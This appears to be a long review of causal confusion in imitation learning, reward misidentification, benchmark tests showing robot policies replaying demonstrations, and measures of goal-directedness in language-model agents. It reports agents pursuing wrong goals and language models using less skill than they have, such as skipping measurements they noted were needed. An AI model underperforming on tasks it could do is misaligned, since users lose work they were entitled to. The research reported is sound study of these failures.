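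In the car example, suppose that a policy using only the pedestrian earns 10, one using both the pedestrian and the light earns 2, and policies using only the light or neither earn 1 each. Regression on these four results gives the pedestrian a weight of (10 + 2)/2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 5 and the light a weight of (2 + 1)/2 − (10 + 1)/2 = −4. The next graph would include the pedestrian with about 99% probability and the light with about 2%.

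To intervene by expert query, the method runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations, then picks those where the policies for different graphs disagree most. The expert says what to do in each situation, and the method gives more weight to graphs whose policies agree with the expert. A good query would be what to do when a pedestrian is in front of the car and the car's brake light is off.

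In MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution brought rewards close to those of the comparison policies within tens of episodes, and the method correctly identified the previous action as irrelevant. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched a comparison policy that used the same compressed images without the printed number, and in Enduro it recovered part of the lost performance. When the researchers varied the factors the method had rejected in Pong, the printed number changed but the ball and paddles did not move.

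DAgger, an older method, also relies on the expert's help. It runs the imitator, collects the expert's choice of action in the situations the imitator reaches, adds these answers to the training data and retrains. Expert queries earned more reward than DAgger in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar, and tens of thousands in Hopper, to reach similar rewards. This is partly because the new method uses the expert's answers only to find which inputs matter, whereas DAgger uses them to teach the policy what to do. But expert queries did not work in the Atari games, where agreement with the expert predicted reward poorly. Execution worked there, but it used reward information that a pure imitator would not have.

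The method also depends on the inputs being separate factors. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after interventions by policy execution, and from −140 to −165 after expert queries.

Statistical analysis of the recordings could not replace the interventions. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two true causes. A standard method checks which inputs remain informative once the previous state and action are known. All three values then dropped below 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action fully determine the present state. A researcher relying on this method would have concluded that the expert's actions had no causes.

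Some interventions need neither a reward nor an expert who can answer questions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomise the expert's starting state. They keep an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's next few actions. Nobody has braked when a recording starts, so the starting state should not predict the brake light, and the method would hide the light from the imitator. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method never hides a true cause of the expert's actions, although it may keep some irrelevant inputs. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

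### A wrong cue or a wrong aim?

Model A may have no goal, so its reliance on the brake light doesn't show that it has the wrong one. Behavioural cloning scores each predicted action by whether it matches the expert's, not by its consequences. "Brake if the light is on" is a fixed rule that maps an input to an output, which Orseau and colleagues would call a device.

A tester could check this by disconnecting the light from the brake, which would separate the light from the pedestrian as possible causes of braking. If the car brakes whenever the tester switches the light on, the light is a cue for braking. Having the light on would be a plausible goal only if the car also turned it on by other means, such as pressing an unfamiliar button that controlled it. A car that had only learned to brake when the light is on would have no reason to press the button.

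Some cloned policies do behave as though they had goals. If the company trained its courier on recordings of a person fetching parcels from many different places, the courier might learn to fetch parcels from new places too. But if the parcel was always beside a blue door in those recordings, the courier might instead learn to head for blue doors from anywhere in the building. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work treated causal confusion as a reason agents fail to learn goal-directed behaviour at all, but that it can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. A tester who has found a wrong cue therefore still has to work out what the policy uses it for. The Pong agents, for example, may have used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

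### Confusion about the reward

The case for a wrong aim is stronger when the confusion lies in a learned reward function. In preference-based reward learning, people compare pairs of trajectories, and a network learns a reward r that predicts their choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers B is

P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

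An agent then learns by reinforcement learning to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known true reward so they could check the result. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

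| Task | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward did badly at the real task but earned more of the learned reward than the good policy did. The trained policy was therefore good at collecting a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour. If it had simply failed to learn, it should have earned little of either reward.

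In most of the trajectories used to train the feeding robot, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, instead of a smaller distance. The two are nearly the same in front of the face, but once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling while the distance grows. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and even behind it. Hiding irrelevant inputs would not have prevented this, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network used it in the wrong way.

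As with the brake light, accuracy on held-out data was a poor predictor of how well the policy would perform. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. The held-out comparisons covered the same kinds of trajectory as the training data, but optimising a policy for the learned reward can produce high-scoring behaviour that was not in any of the comparisons.

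In another test, they hid the food on the spoon from the reward network. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy that couldn't see the food either, but learned from the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. The missing information therefore made the learned reward worse but didn't prevent a policy from performing the task.

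These policies fairly clearly have the wrong aim, but for a different reason than the CoinRun agent, which trained on the correct reward and still learned to go to the end of the level. The feeding robot's reward was already wrong, so the robot was doing what its training encouraged. Tien and colleagues draw the same distinction between their results and goal misgeneralization. A tester with access to the learned reward can check whether the reward or the policy training is at fault by comparing the scores it gives to a good policy and the bad one. If the bad policy scores higher, training the policy for longer will not help.

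### The distribution-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the brake-light problem is a case of covariate shift rather than causal confusion, meaning that the policy meets different inputs from those in its training data. The shift comes from feedback. When a car brakes by mistake, its next input contains evidence of braking, so it brakes again.

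Such errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step episode. It has about a Tε chance of making a mistake, which could lead it into unfamiliar situations where it errs for the rest of the episode. The average number of errors per episode can therefore reach about T²ε, compared with Tε for a policy that recovers. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 errors instead of 0.1.

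They object to the causal account because de Haan and colleagues' confounder is not hidden. A confounder normally causes trouble because nobody has measured it, but here the recordings contain the previous observation and action. If the expert's behaviour covers every situation and the learner has unlimited data and a flexible enough network, behavioural cloning will recover the expert's policy. On this view, causal confusion results from too little data or an unsuitable network.

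In the illustrative recording, a policy that relies on the pedestrian is right in all 1,000 frames and one that relies on the light is right in 990, so the better rule fits the data better. But only 10 frames distinguish the two policies, and a light may be much easier for a network to detect than a pedestrian. With enough frames that distinguish them, training should favour the policy that relies on the pedestrian.

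Spencer and colleagues also tested behavioural cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 expert trajectories each. It came close to the expert in most of them, scoring 3,258 to the expert's 3,554 in Hopper and 4,605 to 4,487 in HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. They also repeated experiments in which earlier researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. This weakens the claim that the fault is unavoidable in those tasks, though there is still evidence that some ordinary training runs produce it.

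In Qi, Abbeel and Grover's *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), behavioural cloning from a few thinned-out demonstrations did badly in Hopper even without the previous action as an input, with a return of 127 against the expert's 3,570. GAIL, which rewards an imitator for producing trajectories that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's, achieved 3,506. When Qi and colleagues added the previous action in a test of transfer to new conditions, GAIL's return dropped to 579. De Haan and colleagues had found that the previous action had no significant effect on GAIL. The studies used different data and test conditions, so they don't settle whether GAIL is immune to causal confusion.

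### When the expert knows something the imitator doesn't

Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. Later work has concentrated on this case. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who has heard the weather forecast and slows down for ice that the car's cameras can't see. In the recordings, fast driving is evidence that there is no ice. A cloned policy whose inputs include its own past actions may therefore treat its own speed as evidence that the road is safe.

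They make this precise with a choice between five levers. The expert knows which one is special and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The special lever gives a reward with probability 3/4, and the others with probability 1/4. Suppose the imitator pulls a lever at random and gets no reward. That failure makes the lever a third as likely as any other to be special. But a perfect behavioural clone also treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, which multiplies the lever's relative likelihood by six. Pulling the lever and failing therefore makes the clone treat it as twice as likely as any other to be special. The clone gives it a probability of 1/3, but the correct probability is 1/13.

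The imitator in this example can solve the problem by treating past actions as interventions, which carry no information about the lever, and learning only from their results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar problem for 2,000 steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Under some settings, the clone kept pulling its first lever and was right only one time in five. Methods that let the imitator act during training matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. Swamy and colleagues attribute the problem to the missing information and describe covariate shift as its effect, which reconciles much of the disagreement.

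*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the clearest argument that the two faults are separate. In one of its examples, a traveller chooses once between an exposed route, which works only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which works three times out of four. Wind blows a quarter of the time in training, so the routes work equally often, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing. The imitator doesn't know which way the expert is facing but has a compass, which the wind deflects.

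The compass predicts the expert's choice 75% of the time, while always guessing the sheltered route is right only 67% of the time, so cloning favours the compass. But the compass points to the exposed route more often when the wind is blowing. In training, following the compass succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 75% for always taking the sheltered route. If the wind later blows three quarters of the time, following the compass succeeds 40% of the time, and the sheltered route still succeeds 75% of the time.

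There is only one decision, so errors can't accumulate, and the training data cover every combination of inputs. Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting the training situations, as many remedies for covariate shift do, would still produce the policy that follows the compass. The compass is the best predictor of the expert's action in each situation, but the imitator should not take the action it predicts.

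The same work also shows that a cloned policy can fail without causal confusion. A policy that used only suitable inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, but 71% in a larger one and 31% with a humanoid robot on longer journeys. It gradually drifted off the expert's path, which is ordinary compounding error. Methods that chose suitable inputs and also practised in the environment averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. These methods require the causal graph in advance, which someone testing a real robot often won't know.

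The dispute matters more for repairing a policy than for testing it. Switching the brake light by hand would show that model A depends on it, whatever the reason. But more varied recordings could fix the model only if they include everything the driver reacted to.

### Imitation learning in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers still struggle to decide how much history to give a policy. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations often makes robot imitators worse, and that copying earlier actions is only one of the false patterns they can learn. *Workspace Models* (September 2026) still lists causal confusion among the risks of long histories. Hiding the past is not a general solution, because a robot that must return an object to its original place has to remember where that was.

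Newer policies can also have the opposite fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, first on the expert's actions and then on the policy's. They computed

action predictability ratio = (prediction error on the expert) / (prediction error on the policy)

A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions follow from its previous ones more closely than the expert's do, which suggests copying. Older policies, which predict a single best action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, had ratios far below 1, so they used their past too little. Training them to both reproduce their past actions and predict future ones brought the ratio close to the expert's and raised success rates. The ratio is a useful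 warning sign, but smooth movement could also raise it. To know what the policy relies on, a tester would have to alter the recorded history and see whether the next action changes.

De Haan and colleagues' search over graphs has been hard to extend to camera images. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), the image network produces 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 numbers, too many to try every combination. The researchers built a search for relevant inputs into a modern robot policy and improved its generalisation. But when they gave this policy all the inputs at once, its success rate was only 2%. They suspect this was partly because of irrelevant information and partly because the policy had seldom trained with every input present. *GABRIL* (2025) avoids the search by recording where human experts look and training the policy to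 attend to the same places.

In self-driving research, the car's own motion is the modern counterpart of the brake light. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes how networks that receive the car's speed and similar measurements can use them to plan a route and bypass the scene outside. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026), networks have achieved competitive driving scores using only the car's own state and navigation instructions. Newer systems add a language model that can describe the scene, and they drive better in simulation. The same paper warns that standard driving scores can't show whether this improvement comes from understanding the causes of good driving or from new shortcuts through language.

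## Robot policies that replay demonstrations

If the courier robot fails after someone repaints the walls, it may just be because the new image is unfamiliar to its network, as with the simplified Atari games. It is more informative if someone moves the parcel across the room, in plain view, and the robot makes exactly the same trip as before. A robot that could see the parcel and was trying to collect it would have changed course. An unfamiliar image is also a less likely explanation in this case, because a confused robot would probably move differently from usual. Either the robot doesn't notice where the parcel is, or the parcel's position doesn't affect what it does.

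Researchers have run many tests of this kind on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Many are language models fine-tuned on recordings of people operating robots. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Most studies report success rates on four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The best policies now succeed on these more than 95% of the time.

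*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by so little that a person would hardly notice. A policy could therefore score well by memorising one route per task.

### Moving, replacing and removing the target

Zhou and colleagues tested the policies OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the four suites.

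| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93–0.99 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Objects look different | 0.81–0.98 | 0.79–0.95 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Instruction reworded | 0.96–0.98 | 0.82–0.97 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Different surroundings | 0.00–0.98 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.46–0.73 |
| Objects moved | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Different task | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |

When the objects moved, OpenVLA and π0 almost never succeeded. π0.5 did better, but its results were nearly all-or-nothing. In the Goal suite, it averaged 0.38, with success rates of at least 0.88 on four tasks and 0.00 on the other six. On those four tasks, it may have found the moved objects, or its usual route may still have worked.

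Zhou and colleagues also found that the arm moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the target with an unrelated object, moved it, removed it, or replaced the instruction with a meaningless string such as "xxx". In one task, the policy was told to put salad dressing in a basket but went to pick up the alphabet soup that had taken the dressing's place. When the target was removed, the arm still reached for it. The evidence is pictures of example runs, without counts, so we don't know how often the policies behaved like this.

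Removing the target is also a weaker test than moving it. Every demonstration contained the object, so the policies were never trained on what to do when there is nothing to pick up. Even a policy that normally locates the object might default to the most common movement in its training data when the object is missing. Moving the object avoids this problem because the policy has already learned to reach for objects.

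A target can also disappear in ordinary use, as *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes. When an object slips out of the gripper on the way to its destination, the policy may continue along its learned path and make the placing motion with an empty gripper, because the demonstrations rarely show a slip.

### New viewpoints, starting poses and instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of change. The table gives some of the policies' success rates, in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA.

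| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

Several policies fell from around 95% to below 30% after modest changes of viewpoint or starting pose. Across all ten policies, scores dropped by an average of about 62 points when the camera was moved and about 60 when the arm's starting pose was changed. Rewording the instruction lowered scores by 25 points, less than any other change except a new background.

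Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank to find out why rewording mattered so little. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in the Object suite and much worse only in the Long suite. They then changed both the instruction and the goal to another object in the same scene, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. The success rate dropped almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies tend to ignore language completely.

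LIBERO makes it easy for a policy to succeed by replaying demonstrations. Hou and Zhao (2026) note that the benchmark gives each layout only one task, so a policy can usually tell from the scene what to do. The Goal suite is an exception, since its ten tasks share a bowl, a plate, a stove and other objects.

More recent results show that some policies do depend on the instruction. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave policies an instruction from another task in the same scene. With the wrong instruction, the original OpenVLA lost nearly all its success in every suite. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 lost all their success in the Goal suite, which was also the only suite where rewording the correct instruction hurt them.

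A policy can depend on its instruction without understanding it. Rewording the instructions lowered the original OpenVLA's score in the Spatial suite by 38 points, from 85.6% to 47.6%. A policy that used the exact wording to select a memorised route would show this pattern, because rewording would stop it from selecting the right one. When Li and colleagues trained the policy further on varied wordings, the drop disappeared, and the policy still relied on its instruction. After the same amount of extra training on the original wording, the drop was still 32 points.

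These losses seem to conflict with the table from *LIBERO-PRO*, where rewording never lowered a suite's average by more than 0.08. *LIBERO-PRO* also contradicts this result in its introduction, which states that the policies cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions. The "OpenVLA" in that study was probably OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, since its 97% average on the unchanged tasks matches that version and not the original.

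### Replay or a rival goal?

The policies that reached for the old spot might have learned a goal of their own, most plausibly to bring the gripper to where the object had always stood and close it there. This would explain why the arm went to the same spot whether the object was there, had moved or had vanished.

But a new starting pose should distinguish seeking the old spot from replay, as moving the start did in Langosco and colleagues' grid. A policy that seeks the old spot should still reach it and find the object there. All ten of Fei and colleagues' policies lost between 45 and 88 points when the starting pose changed. Together with the unchanged reach for a missing object, this suggests that the policies replay demonstrations.

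However, the policies also depend on their camera images. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the images, the success rate fell to nearly zero. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) moved the target in the Object suite by increasing distances. Along one axis of the table, π0.5 succeeded 91% of the time when the target was 7 cm from its usual place, 60% at 14 cm, 11% at 28 cm and never at 35 cm. A gripper that always closed at the old spot would normally miss an object 14 cm away. π0.5 seems to follow a familiar route and correct it by sight, but only when the target is fairly close to its usual place.

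Missing skill could also explain much of the loss from new starting poses. A policy with the right goal would still fail if it couldn't steer from an unfamiliar pose. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the final part of a policy, so that it described movements relative to a direction it chose at each step instead of in fixed coordinates. The modified policy succeeded 66% of the time from new starting poses, compared with 50% for the best of Fei and colleagues' policies. As with the relative positions that helped some Atari agents, this suggests that how a policy represents movement matters a great deal. The change is unlikely to have given the policy a better goal.

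Animal psychologists have a similar problem, and they use outcome devaluation to tell habits from goal-directed acts. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with a drug that caused nausea. They then tested the rats at the lever without delivering food, so that the rats could learn nothing new from pressing. The rats pressed less, which is evidence that they had been pressing to get the food. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing despite the devaluation, as expected of a habit. The nearest equivalent for these robots is a new instruction, which changes what counts as success without changing the scene. When given one, Fei and colleagues' policies mostly carried on with the old task. Unlike a rat's habit, a cloned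 policy's routine need not have begun as an attempt to achieve anything.

A routine can also be tied to an object instead of a place. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a real robot arm to do one thing with each of two objects, such as rotating a carrot by 90° and moving a banana back by 5 cm. The objects started in varied positions, so the policies had to find them. π0.5 and another policy, OTTER, were almost perfect on the trained combinations but failed when told to rotate the banana. The researchers attribute this to the part of each policy that produces the movements, which processes images, language and the arm's state as a single sequence. They argue that with only a few demonstrations, this design encourages a policy to tie each skill to the object that always went with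 it, which is a form of causal confusion. They also argue that more data alone would not be a practical fix.

### When the test misleads

*LIBERO-PRO*'s leaderboard ranks policies by their average score across all kinds of change, which hides whether a policy is replaying demonstrations. New colours and reworded instructions leave the layout and task unchanged, so a memorised route still works. OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall even though it never succeeds when the objects move or the task changes. Singh and Kanjilal compared it with their own policy, RageVLA. On positions and tasks, OpenVLA averages 0.00 and RageVLA 0.55. On appearance and wording, OpenVLA averages 0.95 and RageVLA 0.83, so a tester who tried only these irrelevant changes would have preferred the policy that replays.

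The "different task" scores have a more serious problem. *LIBERO-PRO* stores each new instruction inside a task file, but the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the file's name, which doesn't change. Unless the tester corrects this, the software gives the policy the old instruction but scores it on the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction exactly would score zero.

On the leaderboard, π0.5 scores 0.01 on changed tasks. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-evaluation, posted in a discussion thread about the benchmark's code, in which π0.5 scored 0.04 with the instruction taken from the file name and 0.26 with the correct one. They could not determine which instruction each leaderboard entry had used. Wang and colleagues also state that taking the instruction from the file name produces near-zero scores by construction. With the correct instruction, their two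 versions of π0.5 scored between 11% and 61% on changed tasks, depending on the suite.

The near-zero task scores are therefore poor evidence of replay. The error could also have inflated the scores for reworded instructions, because the policies may never have received the new wording. But π0.5 still scored 0.96 in the independent re-evaluation, where it did receive the new wording. Fei and colleagues changed the instruction along with the goal when they swapped targets, so their results are better evidence of replay.

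The scores for moved objects don't have this problem, because the instruction stays the same. But they differ between versions of the same policy, so a result for one version of π0.5 may not hold for another. On the leaderboard, π0.5 succeeds 20% of the time with moved objects in the Spatial suite, while Wang and colleagues' two versions succeeded 64% and 70% of the time.

Other faults in a benchmark can make a policy look worse than it is. Singh and Kanjilal found that some of *LIBERO-PRO*'s larger displacements put the target out of the arm's reach or the basket off the table. At 35 cm, half of the 200 episodes were impossible for any policy. Impossible episodes don't explain π0.5's score of 11% at 28 cm, because every episode at that distance along the tested axis was solvable.

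Rewording can also change what an instruction means. A member of Li and colleagues' team checked 240 reworded instructions that a language model had approved as equivalent, and judged that 78 changed the task. When the team counted only the other 162, the measured losses stayed within their original margins of error, but a tester could not have known this without checking.

### Altering what the policy perceives

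Singh and Kanjilal built RageVLA to avoid replay. They turned LIBERO's demonstrations into 132,610 new ones by placing objects and furniture at random, adjusting the arm's path to match, and keeping only the runs that succeeded in simulation. One part of the system recognises the objects in the camera image and passes their positions to a second part, which chooses movements. The second part also receives a summary of the whole image and input from a wrist camera.

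Because the positions are a separate input, the researchers could falsify them without changing the images. They gave each listed object the position of another. They also tried removing the list or the wrist information. The table shows the success rates in the Object suite, each from 200 episodes.

| Input to the policy | Original layout | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.965 | 0.965 |
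| Wrist information removed | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Object list removed | 0.965 | 0.69 |
| Object positions shuffled | 0.215 | 0.03 |

False positions on the list cut RageVLA's success rate in the original layout from 0.965 to 0.215. Memorised routes would still have worked in that layout, so if RageVLA had been replaying them, the false positions should have made little difference. The drop is good evidence that the positions on the list influence its movements.

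The evidence would be stronger if Singh and Kanjilal had reported where the gripper went. A policy that reached for the false position would clearly be using the list to find its target. But the list and the image had always agreed in training, so the contradiction might simply have disrupted the policy. Without the list, RageVLA lost nothing in the original layout but more than a quarter of its success when the objects were swapped, so it may still have some advantage in familiar layouts.

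Singh and Kanjilal work for the company ragento.ai and were testing their own system. All their results come from simulation, with one training run per model size. They also changed the training data and the form of the input together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Even if the result holds up, it shows only that RageVLA uses the objects' positions, and a policy could do that while pursuing the wrong object.

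### The best results so far

RageVLA's larger version has the highest overall score on *LIBERO-PRO* among learned policies, at 0.73, but it averages 0.56 on moved objects and changed tasks alone. Wang and colleagues tried to improve π0.5 without retraining it by having a second policy take over the remaining steps after a failure. In their best version, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs that directed the two policies and could add movements of its own. This version averaged 51.5% on the same kinds of change, with only 50 episodes per condition.

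*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model writes a program for each task, runs it on practice layouts, inspects the failures and repairs the program. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system succeeded 99% of the time across 80 *LIBERO-PRO* tasks. The programs use perception and motion-planning tools, so they can work out a new path when an object moves. Singh and Kanjilal report that on the ten Goal tasks with moved objects, the two most successful language models needed roughly an hour and $12 to $18 per task. These results show that the tasks are feasible, but not that policies trained on demonstrations have stopped replaying them.

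Learned policies have improved a great deal on *LIBERO-Plus*. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success from new starting poses and 91.2% with reworded instructions. But a *LIBERO-Plus* average evidently can't substitute for a separate test of reworded instructions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the policy with the best *LIBERO-Plus* average (85.3%) came only fourth on such a test, where success ranged from 51% to 82%.

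Changes that require a different movement remain harder. The policy in *StellaVLA* (2026), which receives a structured demonstration as part of its input, averaged 85.1% on *LIBERO-Plus*. It scored 23.5 points higher than a similar policy when the camera moved but only 0.1 points higher when the objects moved, because the demonstration then no longer matched the scene. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six models in about 196,000 simulated episodes and found that they still struggled when a scene change required different behavior.

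## Telling missing skill from a missing or different goal in language-model agents

A robot policy has to learn its goal from demonstrations, whereas a language-model agent receives a written instruction. The agent reasons in text and acts by writing commands that other software carries out. When it fails, the tester knows what goal it was supposed to have, but not whether it lacked the skill, had the skill but didn't fully use it, or was partly pursuing something else.

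Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent could have done the intended task in the test setting. Researchers have since tried two ways to control for skill in language models. One is to measure the component skills separately and calculate what the agent would achieve if it used them fully. The other is to read the agent's picture of its surroundings from its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) and check whether its actions made sense given that picture.

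### Measuring the component skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_max] − E[R₀])

where E[R] is the agent's average score on a task and E[R₀] is the average score of an agent that acts at random. E[R_max] is the best average score that any policy with the agent's own level of skill could achieve. A GD of 1 means that the agent used its skills fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated its skills.

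Their tasks involve between three and five blocks, each from 5 to 10 cm high:

- In Information Gathering, the agent builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy.
- In Cognitive Effort, it learns the heights at the start and divides all the blocks into two towers, making the lower tower as high as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it must also build those towers. One action in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
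- The Combined task is the same, except that the agent has to measure the blocks first.

The noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so one reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm. The agent knows that the readings are noisy and that repeating them helps.

To find E[R_max] for Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues first had the agent only estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest, and averaged the true heights of the towers over 10,000 runs. For the other tasks, they also measured how many arrangements the agent could generate, how accurately it evaluated them, whether it picked the best, and how faithfully it built a given one.

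Here is an example with illustrative numbers. The blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm high, so the best tower is 17 cm and two random blocks average 15 cm. One agent estimates heights well when that is its only task, and the simulation predicts that it should average 16.9 cm. Its actual towers average 16.5 cm, so

GD = (16.5 − 15) / (16.9 − 15) ≈ 0.79

Another agent's towers also average 16.5 cm, but its estimates are poorer and the simulation predicts exactly that result, so its GD is 1. The two agents' towers have the same average height, but only the first agent had skill it didn't use.

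### Skills that the models did not use

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not use their skills fully, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and the margins of error are too wide to tell whether they fell short.

Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement, yet did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

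The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a separate test where a tower collapsed and the agent could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model, at least within this one simple environment.

A low score could still come from lacking a skill that nobody measured, such as combining the steps. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach to the tasks, although they needed prompting to look beyond their first arrangement. Long conversations can also make language models less accurate, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate steps in one continuous conversation. These models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the main cause of their low scores.

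High scores are less trustworthy than low ones. If a model also makes little effort in the component tests, the testers will underestimate its skill and therefore overestimate its goal-directedness. A courier robot that sought the blue door instead of the parcel would also score 1 if the parcel were always there, because the formula compares amounts of success and doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

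Even a reliable low score doesn't show why the agent held back. Training may have taught it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and such a background goal would conflict with careful measurement. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better on Information Gathering but still fell well short of what its skills allowed. One could test a suspected background goal with the same formula, for example by scoring the runs on speed instead of tower height.

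The study's method is more useful today than its scores. The models it tested are now old, and it left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

### An agent in a grid

An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose activations researchers can inspect. The agent received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It moved one square at a time and was prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

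In early trials with hidden squares, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. The researchers could not have told a lack of skill from a lack of a goal in this version, so they dropped it and let the agent see the whole grid.

The agent ran ten times on each of 300 generated grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to dense mazes. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97% in the smallest grids to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in the densest mazes.

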